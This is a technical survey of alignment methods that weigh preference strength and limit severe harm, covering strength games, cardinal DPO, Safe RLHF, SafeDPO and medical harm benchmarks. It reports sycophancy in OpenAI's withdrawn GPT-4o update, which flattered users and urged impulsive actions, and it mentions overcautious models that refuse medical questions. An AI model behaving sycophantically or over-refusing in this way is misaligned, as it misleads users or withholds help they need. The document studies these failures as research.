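No response beats the mixture, so no policy can beat it either. In a three-response cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates vote on several budget proposals, and A leads B by 40 votes, B leads C by 10 and C leads A by 10. The rule gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3.

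Making A more harmful makes B more likely, even though the harm appears only in the comparison between A and C. A keeps some probability because it is the only response that beats B, and a policy that always produced B would lose to it. C becomes less likely because it beats only A, which is now rare, and still loses to B.

If C beats A by $K$, the probabilities of A, B and C are $1/(K+2)$, $K/(K+2)$ and $1/(K+2)$. Raising $K$ from 10 to 1,000 reduces A's probability from 8.3 percent to about 0.1 percent, but the expected loss from producing A instead of C, $K/(K+2)$, rises from 0.83 to almost 1. The expected harm therefore increases with severity, even though the harm becomes rarer.

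A method that ignores the cycle and gives each response a single score can be safer here. The least-squares fit to the three strengths gives scores of −3 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. These scores reverse the preferences for A over B and for B over C, but they rank A, the harmful response, last. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reference policy that produces all three responses equally often, a policy based on these scores would produce A only 0.2 percent of the time.

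If A in this example is seriously harmful, B should beat it too, unless B is nearly as bad. A may beat B because judges overlook A's harm in that comparison but notice it when they compare A with C, perhaps because C includes a warning. In that case, the cycle is a labeling mistake. If judges noticed the harm both times and preferred B to A by 9, B would beat both alternatives and the strength game would always choose it.

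### Cycles among people and within one person

Cycles can arise when people disagree, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Suppose also that everyone values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, except that A gravely harms the second group and is worth −10 to them. The average utilities are then about −2.3 for A and 1 for both B and C. Ranking the responses by average utility removes the cycle, because each response has a single average. A developer who can measure and compare people's utilities therefore needs the strength game only if individual people have circular preferences.

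Brandl and Brandt use Fishburn's framework to argue for a rule that ignores strength. They prove that if people may rank the outcomes in any order, only one rule for combining preferences treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two. The rule sets each person's $\phi$ to 1, 0 or −1 for any two definite outcomes and sums these values across people, which gives the payoffs of the win-rate game.

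The argument depends on the last condition. In one of its examples, the first person values three alternatives at 1, 0 and 0, and the second values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The first alternative has the higher total, by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second alternative rises to 1/2, the second alternative wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither person has changed which of the two they prefer. This violates the condition, but the first person's preference is now half as strong, so anyone who thinks strength should count would welcome the change. The condition is more persuasive when a developer rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as in this example, because adding a much worse third alternative can then shrink the measured strength of preference between the first two.

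### Models that score pairs

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a general preference model that can represent cycles. The model turns each response into a list of numbers and uses two responses' lists to calculate a signed score for the pair. In the simplest version, each response is a position on a clock face, and the score is the sine of the angle between the two positions. Three responses at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. Longer lists combine several clock faces, with weights that depend on the prompt. The model processes each response only once, so scoring every pair among 100 responses takes 100 passes instead of 4,950.

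On four datasets with cycles, the model predicted 100 percent of the preferences, compared with 50.0 to 62.9 percent for a Bradley–Terry reward model. Any ranking of three responses must get at least one preference in a cycle wrong, so a model that gives each response a single score can get at most 67 percent right. But the researchers built the cycles into the data, so the test does not show how common cycles are.

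The same researchers train a policy to maximize its average pair score against its own earlier versions, which has the form of a strength game. But they define the score as the log-odds of the preference probability and usually learn it from binary labels. They also offer a squared loss for continuous scores, which still requires the scores to match preference probabilities. The scores therefore measure certainty, and they measure strength only if the logistic formula describes people's choices.

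The table shows how much this can matter. In the second and third rows, a fifth of judges miss A's harm when comparing A with C, while 99.9 percent agree on each of the other two comparisons.

| Payoff | A over B | B over C | C over A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-minus-loss, unanimous judges | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Win-minus-loss, a fifth miss the harm | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.6 | 38% | 23% | 38% |
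| Log-odds, a fifth miss the harm | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| True strength | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8% | 83% | 8% |

The log-odds game produces the harmful response even more often than the win-rate game, because the harm is the least obvious of the three differences.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add an ordinary reward difference to the general preference model's score. In the strength example, A, B and C would have rewards of −3, 0 and 3, plus a cycle in which each response beats the next by 4. C would then beat A by $6 + 4 = 10$, and A would beat B by $-3 + 4 = 1$. They do this because a single clock face cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, and no fixed number of clock faces is enough for every possible cycle. This could matter for safety if one safe answer should beat several unsafe ones that form a cycle. But they also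 define the combined score as log-odds and train it on binary labels.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clock faces separate during reinforcement learning and rescales the scores on each to have the same spread across the eight responses sampled for a prompt. This prevents one quality, such as length, from dominating. The resulting model won 56.5 percent of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 percent for similar training with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But after rescaling, a large difference in safety between responses can have the same effect as a small one.

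Other games transform the preference probability before using it as a payoff. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies a general function $\Psi$ of the share of people who prefer one response to another, and Zhang and Ranganath describe similar games. If judges are unanimous about every pair in a three-response cycle, giving each response probability 1/3 is a solution for any such function, however harmful one of the responses is.

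### Squared losses without Bradley–Terry

IPO and RIPO, Viano and colleagues' adaptation of IPO to use ratings, do not assume Bradley–Terry, but neither can represent a cycle. Both fit differences between log-ratios, and each response has only one log-ratio. In a cycle of three responses with one label per pair, IPO's target for each difference is $1/(2\lambda)$, but the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit sets each difference to zero, which leaves the responses' relative probabilities unchanged from the reference policy. RIPO adds a scaled rating gap to each target. These gaps cancel around the cycle, so the best fit matches them exactly and the comparisons have no effect.

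Cardinal DPO, the regression method from Whitfill and Slocum, comes closer because its labelers name an amount for each pair, and those amounts can be circular. But it fits the amounts with one score per response, and in the strength example those scores would be −3, 0 and 3.

### Using graded labels for pairs

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, come closer to a strength game by using grades as payoffs. They trained a language model to reason about two responses and then grade the preference from −3 to 3, using the human labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. While training a policy, they sampled four responses to each prompt, graded every pair and entered the grades in a skew-symmetric table. Each response's training signal was the average of its row, including a 0 for the response against itself, divided by a measure of the size of the table's grades.

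If the grades could go up to 10, the row averages in the strength example would be −3 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, so training would first shift the policy toward C. As C became common, B's average would rise because B beats C. So the method responds somewhat to cycles, even though Hong and colleagues derive it by treating each grade as a difference between two rewards, which rules cycles out. The method also loses differences in strength between prompts because it divides by the overall size of the grades, so tripling every grade for a prompt would leave the training signal almost unchanged.

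On AlpacaEval 2, their policy had a length-corrected win rate of 31.9 percent with graded preferences and 31.6 percent with binary ones, compared with 27.5 percent for ordinary training with a Bradley–Terry reward model. The small difference between graded and binary is little evidence for or against grades, because the two reward models learned from different sets of examples, about 4,000 graded and 6,000 binary. The binary version also estimates strength indirectly, by recording a smaller difference the longer the reward model reasons about a pair. Reasoning length, like human response time, may indicate how difficult the comparison is rather than how much is at stake.

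### The data a strength game would need

A strength game needs strengths reported directly for pairs of responses. Differences between separate ratings can't represent circular preferences because they always sum to zero around a cycle. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) notes that the strengths between definite outcomes determine all those between lotteries, so labelers would not have to judge gambles. But they would have to compare several responses to the same prompt, because a dataset with only one pair per prompt cannot contain a cycle. Comparing every pair takes 3 judgments for three responses and 28 for eight, though a model such as the general preference model could fill in missing judgments.

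The strengths also need a meaningful zero, a common unit and enough range. Amounts of money meet these requirements better than grades do. If the highest grade is 3, C's win over A in the example counts as 3 instead of 10, and the strength game produces A 20 percent of the time instead of 8 percent.

Finally, a developer has to distinguish real cycles from errors. If different people judge the three pairs, a cycle may reflect only their different standards, so the same person should judge all three. Even then, the reported strengths will rarely cancel exactly. In the example they add up to 12. If each report had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the total would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a total of 12 would be hard to explain by chance but a total of 3 would not. If most totals were as small as 3, a developer could use single scores and lose little.

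## Do these objectives reduce serious harm, or only raise scores?

Training on preference strength often raises win rates and reward-model accuracy, and there is some evidence that it gets more of the important preferences right. None of the main experiments counted serious harms, so it is unknown whether this training reduces them. Most of the experiments also measured success with tests that don't account for preference strength, and language models supplied many of the ratings and most of the final verdicts.

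### Priority for strong preferences

The most direct evidence comes from cardinal DPO, which fits a model's reward differences to the amounts labelers would pay. Whitfill and Slocum tested it in three ways. In the test described earlier, two models differed on only three prompts, and training learned only how much weight to give each model in a mixture of the two. Cardinal DPO gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.29 percent for ordinary DPO.

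The labeler was indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, so both methods counted as right. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times. This is a large advantage, but the test used a mixture of two fixed models, which is far simpler than a language model with billions of adjustable weights.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained Mistral-7B on preferences simulated by a public reward model instead of human labelers. Cardinal DPO used the exact reward difference for each pair of responses, while ordinary DPO used only which response had the higher reward. Cardinal DPO improved reward over the starting model by about 50 percent more than ordinary DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. On held-out pairs, the methods were about equal when the reward difference was small, and cardinal DPO did better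 when it was large. But the simulated labels contained no errors, and the reward model that supplied them also graded the results.

With real labels from CardinalPrefs, the advantage was much smaller. The table shows how often each model favored the labeler's preferred response and, in the last row, how often it beat GPT-4 on a public benchmark.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
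| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs with a substantive difference | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO got about as many pairs right as ordinary DPO. It got more of the important pairs right and fewer of the stylistic ones, which is the trade-off it should make. But both models were close to chance overall, and both favored the worse response in more than half of the pairs with a substantive difference. The accuracies on the stylistic pairs equal 6/9 and 5/9, so that sample may have been very small.

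Chittepu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with DPO-PoP, which learns from labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on preferences from UltraFeedback. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model predicted 80.0 percent of test preferences correctly, compared with 71.2 percent for ordinary DPO. When they matched preferences at random, which trains the model more on strong ones, accuracy fell to 71.1 percent. But the randomly matched version's responses were better, winning 62.4 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, compared with 57.8 percent for the more accurate version.

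Chittepu and colleagues explain that the more accurate version got more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones. Pairwise accuracy counts weak and strong preferences equally, so it can rise by nine points while the responses get worse.

### Conflicting evidence on margins and weights

Wang and colleagues used human strength labels to compare margins and weights in reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. In its safety category, the better response refuses an unsafe request that the worse one complies with.

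| Training loss | Overall | Safety | Hard chat questions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

The margin reduced safety errors from 9.5 to 5.4 percent, but the training data contained no unsafe content, so the strength labels could not have taught the model how severe different harms are. The advantage also nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues started from a model they had already trained on helpfulness ratings. Safety scores were then 93.7 for the ordinary loss, 94.0 for the margin and 94.3 for the weight. The starting model scored 94.6 before it was trained on any comparisons.

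The differences were smaller still when Wang and colleagues used the three losses in DPO to train a chatbot. It scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with ordinary DPO, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with a weight, each with an error of about 3 points. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model reached 85.0, so the choice of training method mattered far more than how DPO used preference strength.

Chittepu and colleagues got a different ranking. When they took strengths from UltraFeedback scores, DPO with a margin won 61.3 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while DPO with a weight won only 53.7 percent. DPO with a margin of 1 for every pair, which contains no information about strength, won 54.9 percent. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having any margin, perhaps because it makes DPO move further from the reference policy.

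The two studies differ in model size, label source and whether they mainly tested reward models or written responses, so neither refutes the other. Meta dropped margins for Llama 3, which is another reason not to expect a reliable gain from them.

Safety results also depended on the labels. With strength labels derived from UltraFeedback scores, DPO-PoP raised safety accuracy on RewardBench from 71.5 to 81.9 percent. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, and safety accuracy was 62.5 percent, slightly below ordinary DPO's 64.1. DPO-PoP still won 62.2 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, so people who looked only at win rates would have missed that safety had not improved.

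### Gains from ratings and rankings

In tests of response quality, methods that use both ratings and comparisons have beaten methods that use only one. Viano and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, RDPO, which adds ratings to the reward, did best with all three models. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO, which treats ratings as noisy measurements, did best with two models, and RPO, a rival method that also uses both ratings and comparisons, did best with the third.

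ML-RDPO also beat DPO when only half of the training pairs had ratings, which matters because ratings are expensive to collect. But GPT-4 supplied the ratings and another language model judged the results, so the experiments don't show whether the trained models became less dangerous.

*ResponseRank* reported that learning from rankings of preference strength reduced the amount of data needed. In simulations with a small neural network, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent of the data. Its advantage shrank when the researchers shuffled the simulated response times, so the times contained useful information. On real comparisons from MultiPref, using agreement among annotators to measure strength, it matched the ordinary model's final score on RewardBench 2 with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

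In a control experiment, even random rankings of strength improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test set, compared with an ordinary reward model trained for three passes through the data. The ranking loss therefore seems to reduce overfitting even when the rankings carry no information. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, so the gain from real rankings there is better evidence that strength information matters. The researchers also used the method to train simulated robots and a driving program, which generally did better, but often by less than the margin of error. Nobody has yet tested the method in large-scale training of a chatbot.

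### The circularity problem

The next table compares the sources of strength in these studies with the ways they measured success.

| Study | Main models | Source of preference strength | Main measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Slocum | Mistral-7B | Labelers' stated payments, or a reward model | Labelers' choices, the same reward model, Arena-Hard |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Human strength labels | RewardBench, verdicts by GPT-4-Turbo |
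| Viano and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-4's ratings | Win rates judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Language models' scores and judgments | Win rates judged by a reward model, RewardBench |
| *ResponseRank* | Reward models | Simulated response times, annotator agreement | Simulated utilities, RewardBench 2 |

Win rate is a poor test of whether strength-aware training works. Such training is meant to give up several slight improvements to prevent one serious error. In the earlier example with three prompts, the model that fixes the medical error wins only one comparison in three, so a method that correctly chose this model would fail a win-rate test.

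When strength-aware training raises win rates, it probably does so by improving generalization, reducing overfitting or changing how far the policy moves. Developers would want these benefits even if they didn't care about preference strength. Win rates can therefore rise whether harm becomes more severe, becomes less severe or stays the same.

Weighting the test by preference strength solves part of the problem. Cardinal DPO's lead of 3.9 points on pairs weighted by willingness to pay shows that it learned to favor what the labelers valued. But the weights come from the same labelers who supplied the training data, so if they overlooked a dangerous dose, the weights won't reflect the danger. The same problem arises when language models both rate the training data and judge the results. Chittepu and colleagues judged their results with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied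 the training preferences.

Tests of severity can be circular as well. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model to rank responses by how severely they violate safety guidelines. The model had the highest pairwise accuracy of those tested, and most of the gain came from the added severity data. But the researchers generated the test pairs with the same kind of procedure as the training data, and they do not claim that the result extends to pairs made in a very different way. Pairwise accuracy also counts separating a mild violation from a moderate one the same as separating a harmless answer from a catastrophic one.

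Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt test comes closest to avoiding circularity, because labelers chose between whole models and neither training method used those choices. But the test can't be scaled up to chatbots, because nobody can read everything two chatbots might write and then say which is better overall.

### The missing count of severe harms

Neither the five studies in the table nor the study of the configurable reward model counted how often a trained model gave severely harmful answers. Horwitz and colleagues came closer by testing their risk-adjusted training on the highest-severity prompts, but they reported win rates. Safety-constrained training, such as the Safe RLHF method that *BSO* (2026) describes, models harm directly, using a separate cost model rather than preference strength.

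Measuring rare harms also requires many responses. If a chatbot gives a severely harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, a test of 500 responses has a 61 percent chance of including none. Suppose a new training method halves the rate to one in 2,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer would need about 47,000 responses from each model, and someone would have to judge whether each response was harmful.

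Testers can reduce this number by choosing prompts where harm is likely. The result no longer estimates how often harm occurs in ordinary use, but it can still show which of two models is safer on those prompts.

### Scores that register the size of a failure

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts and each win 600 comparisons with the same reference model. Each win adds 1 unit of utility. Model A's 400 losses are all slight, and each subtracts 1 unit. Model B has 390 slight losses, and its other 10 losses are severely harmful answers that each subtract 100 units.

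| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Win rate, with severe losses counted three times | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Average change in utility | +0.20 | −0.79 |
| Average change on the worst 1% of prompts | −1 | −100 |
| Severely harmful answers | 0 | 10 |

A judge can mark each verdict as slight or strong, and an evaluator can count each strong verdict several times. With a factor of three, Model B's win rate falls by only 1.2 points, and two dozen extra slight wins would more than offset the drop. A larger factor would help, but it would also magnify the error when a judge wrongly gives a strong verdict over a difference in style. If the judge rates a lethal answer and a dull one as equally bad, no factor will weight them differently.

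Worst-case scores measure only a model's worst results. An evaluator can average over the worst prompts, as in the table, or draw several responses to each prompt and keep the worst. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1 percent of the time, a single draw will probably miss it, but 16 draws will include a harmful answer 15 percent of the time. Repeated sampling makes rare failures easier to find without new prompts. This method works only if the scale distinguishes among very bad responses, because otherwise a lethal answer and an unreadable one may both get the lowest score.

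Reward models need a different test, because what matters is whether they learn the right distances between responses. *ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(y)-u(y')|,\; |\hat u(y)-\hat u(y')|\big),$$

where $u$ is the true utility and $\hat u$ is the model's estimate. A value of 1 means that the estimated distances are proportional to the true ones, up to a constant, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about distance. The measure ignores which response is better, so it complements accuracy and cannot replace it. It also requires the true utilities, which researchers have only in simulations.

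### Medical tests that grade severity

Medicine has some of the most developed tests of harm severity. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. Eight language models suggested possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and a physician used language models to merge similar suggestions into a list of 4,249 actions. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three raters agree, and otherwise drops to a lower level.

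In the current version, which covers models up to mid-2026, 20 language models and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37 percent of cases. This comparison is useful because a model that refuses every medical question might look perfectly safe in a test that counts only harmful statements.

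More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer can look complete to the reader. A judge who compares two answers may therefore miss the most common kind of severe error, and weighting strong preferences more heavily would not help.

The benchmark reports a severity-weighted score as well as the share of cases with severe errors. Both are needed because a model can offset a severe error in the weighted score by avoiding enough mild ones. The figures measure potential harm to a patient whose doctor follows the advice exactly. They may be too high, because the automated grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Still, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

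*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from bad advice, and models can rank very differently on the two. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.2 had the lowest average harm from bad advice (0.09) but the second-highest from omissions (1.13). It scored 2 or more for omissions in 24.0 percent of its answers, compared with 15.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 97.7 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Opus, an Anthropic model that was also one of the six, produced the main scores, so small differences should be treated with some caution.

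Grading by physicians is slow. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) instead uses a jury of language models to score medical answers on seven dimensions of harm. This makes it practical to run the large tests needed to detect rare harms. But models trained on similar data may miss the same dangers, and adding more of them would not correct a shared mistake.

An AI system can give good advice on average and still give harmful advice often. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study of an AI system in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics. The system's guidance matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but it made harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of patient visits. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59 percent of those visits, or about 4.6 percent of all visits. Follow-up found no patient who was worse off as a result, so harmful recommendations can be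 far more common than injuries.

### Why evaluators still count wins

A leaderboard that ranks models by mean win rate is harder to manipulate than one that ranks them by average score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many test datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median was 22 of the 24 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under average score. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the medians were 44.5 and 16. Ignoring the size of score differences does not by itself make a leaderboard hard to manipulate. Pairwise majority, which compares two models by which of them wins on more tasks, also ignores size, and its median on BIG-Bench Hard was only 12 tasks.

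A developer who cheats on one task can raise a model's score so much that its average may exceed every rival's. Under win rate, the model can gain no more from that task than a win over every other model. Just as a bounded training objective protects a model from a few faulty rewards, this cap protects the ranking from a few inflated scores, but it also hides a few real disasters.

*Position* (Oh, 2026) examined leading models on ten benchmarks and found that large differences on a few datasets often drive the averages. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average had a lead that was small relative to the variation between datasets, won on no more than 60 percent of the datasets, or fell behind when at most a fifth of them were removed.

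An unusual result on one dataset is a good reason to doubt that a model is better at everything. In a safety test, an unusual result may be the most important one. Evaluators can keep the advantages of win rate by reporting it next to a separate count of severe harms.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had done well in preference tests, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful statements.

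Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it, and the company's other tests generally looked good too. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

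The failure in training came partly from how OpenAI weighted its rewards. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the main failure was in detection, because OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to compare with the favorable preference results. It also gave testers' doubts less weight than users' approval.

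Measuring preference strength would probably not have prevented this. A user who is angry or making an impulsive decision may strongly prefer a model that agrees, so giving more weight to strong preferences could have favored the harmful answer. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That could help with harms that users come to regret, but not with harms they never recognize or harms to other people.

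In a later account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the preference tests look good.

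## Should severe harm be a larger number or a separate limit?

A developer can score severe harm as a very large loss on the same scale as helpfulness, or set a separate limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it. The two approaches are similar because training under a limit on average harm amounts to finding a weight for harm relative to helpfulness. They differ most when nobody can name a sensible weight. A limit is much less useful if the measure of harm covers only whether a response is harmful and not how harmful it is.

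### Why a rating gap is not enough

A rating gap does not distinguish two excellent answers from two terrible ones. If two answers to a medical question both recommend a lethal dose and get the lowest rating, the gap is zero.

HelpSteer2's annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Wang and colleagues left these labels out of the data, and a comparison loss could not have used them because it needs a winner. Few labels were involved, since less than 10 percent of the pairs ended up with fewer than three usable annotations, and in some of those cases annotators had skipped the pair. But the discarded labels were the ones that described how bad the responses were in absolute terms.

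A gap would be enough if one of the two responses were always the same safe alternative, such as a refusal, because each lethal answer would then lose by a wide margin. Methods with a separate safety model do something similar.

### A reward and a cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers whether each of two responses was safe, which was more helpful and which was more harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Asking separate questions made the labels somewhat more consistent, with crowdworkers agreeing 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

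The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, $r(x,y)$. The other labels train a cost model, $c(x,y)$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The cost model's loss includes the usual Bradley–Terry term for each comparison, plus $-\log\sigma(c)$ for every harmful response and $-\log\sigma(-c)$ for every safe one. Each extra term is also a Bradley–Terry term, comparing the response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0. Both lethal answers are more harmful than the borderline response, so training pushes both costs above 0 even if neither answer is worse than the other.

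Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every response the model might give. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le t,$$

where $t$ is a threshold the developer chooses. (Training also includes a KL penalty.) To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, a price for harm that changes during training. It appears here as $\kappa$, since $\lambda$ already stands for the KL penalty. Training repeats four steps:

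1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the two other models score the answers for reward and cost.
2. An update to the model raises $r - \kappa c$, divided by $1+\kappa$ so that a high price does not make the update too large.
3. A moving average of recent costs estimates $\mathbb{E}[c]$.
4. The price rises if the average cost is above the threshold and falls if it is below:

$$\ln \kappa_{\text{new}} = \ln \kappa + \alpha\,\kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - t\big).$$

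In the later rounds of training, Dai and colleagues set the limit $t = -3$ and the step size $\alpha = 0.04$. If the multiplier $\kappa$ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the model is 2 units over the limit and $\kappa$ rises to 1.083. If the average cost then drops to −5, $\kappa$ falls to 0.993. Updating the logarithm of $\kappa$ keeps $\kappa$ positive.

If training with a separate limit converges, the ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{(r-\kappa c)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A single scale on which one unit of harm cancels $\kappa$ units of reward has the same ideal policy. With a limit, the developer chooses the average harm and training determines $\kappa$, whereas with a single scale the developer chooses $\kappa$ and learns the average harm only after training.

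Over three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The limit can't explain all of this improvement, since each round added new comparisons, and researchers added prompts that had tricked the previous model. But Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than a weight that changed during training. In theory, some fixed weight leads to the same final policy, so the advantage probably comes from finding a good weight automatically and adjusting it as the model improves.

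Later work keeps this structure but changes parts of it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same rule for updating the penalty weight to models that also handle images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses make up for harmful ones. Suppose the limit is −3, and 95 percent of a model's responses have a cost of −4 while the other 5 percent have a cost of +10. The average is −3.3, so the model meets the limit even though one response in 20 is harmful.

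Because the limit applies to an average, one severe harm can also take the place of many mild ones. Suppose harmless responses score 0, mildly harmful ones 1 and severely harmful ones 20, and the average may not exceed 0.1. A model can then be mildly harmful in 10 percent of its responses or severely harmful in 0.5 percent. If the cost model scores severe harm at only 4, the limit allows severe harm in 2.5 percent of responses.

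Such an underestimate is likely, because yes-or-no labels and comparisons mainly reflect how sure people are that a response is harmful. Ji and colleagues found that cost scores followed people's safety grades fairly well and crossed zero near the point where people began to call a response safe. This suggests that the cost model often ranks responses in the right order, but not that it scores severe harms high enough relative to mild ones.

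*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer methods that replace the simple average. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD restricts the whole distribution of costs. A model can also look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm, as Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cat-DPO*. They set a separate constraint for each category and adapt the safety margin to it.

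### Forbidding every unsafe response

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter limit on every response. It gives each unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy never produces one, and the ceiling on how far a win-rate objective can suppress a response no longer applies. The method needs only a safety label for each response, with no reward or cost model. It changes the training pairs before applying the DPO loss.

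| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps it |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the winner and the loser |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards it |

Developers can add a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The theory assumes that the reference policy always gives some minimum probability to a safe response, such as a refusal.

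*BSO* connects this strict limit to the single scale. It subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response, so the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - C\,h(x,y))/\lambda},$$

where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The penalty makes unsafe responses rarer by a factor of $e^{C/\lambda}$, and as $C$ grows, the policy approaches the strict limit. SafeDPO is one member of a family of losses based on this formula.

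In theory, a larger penalty never makes unsafe responses more common. But in *BSO*'s experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a penalty of 30 worked best. At 40 and above, the model became more cautious without becoming safer. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a very large margin made responses less helpful, although in their theory the margin does not change the ideal policy.

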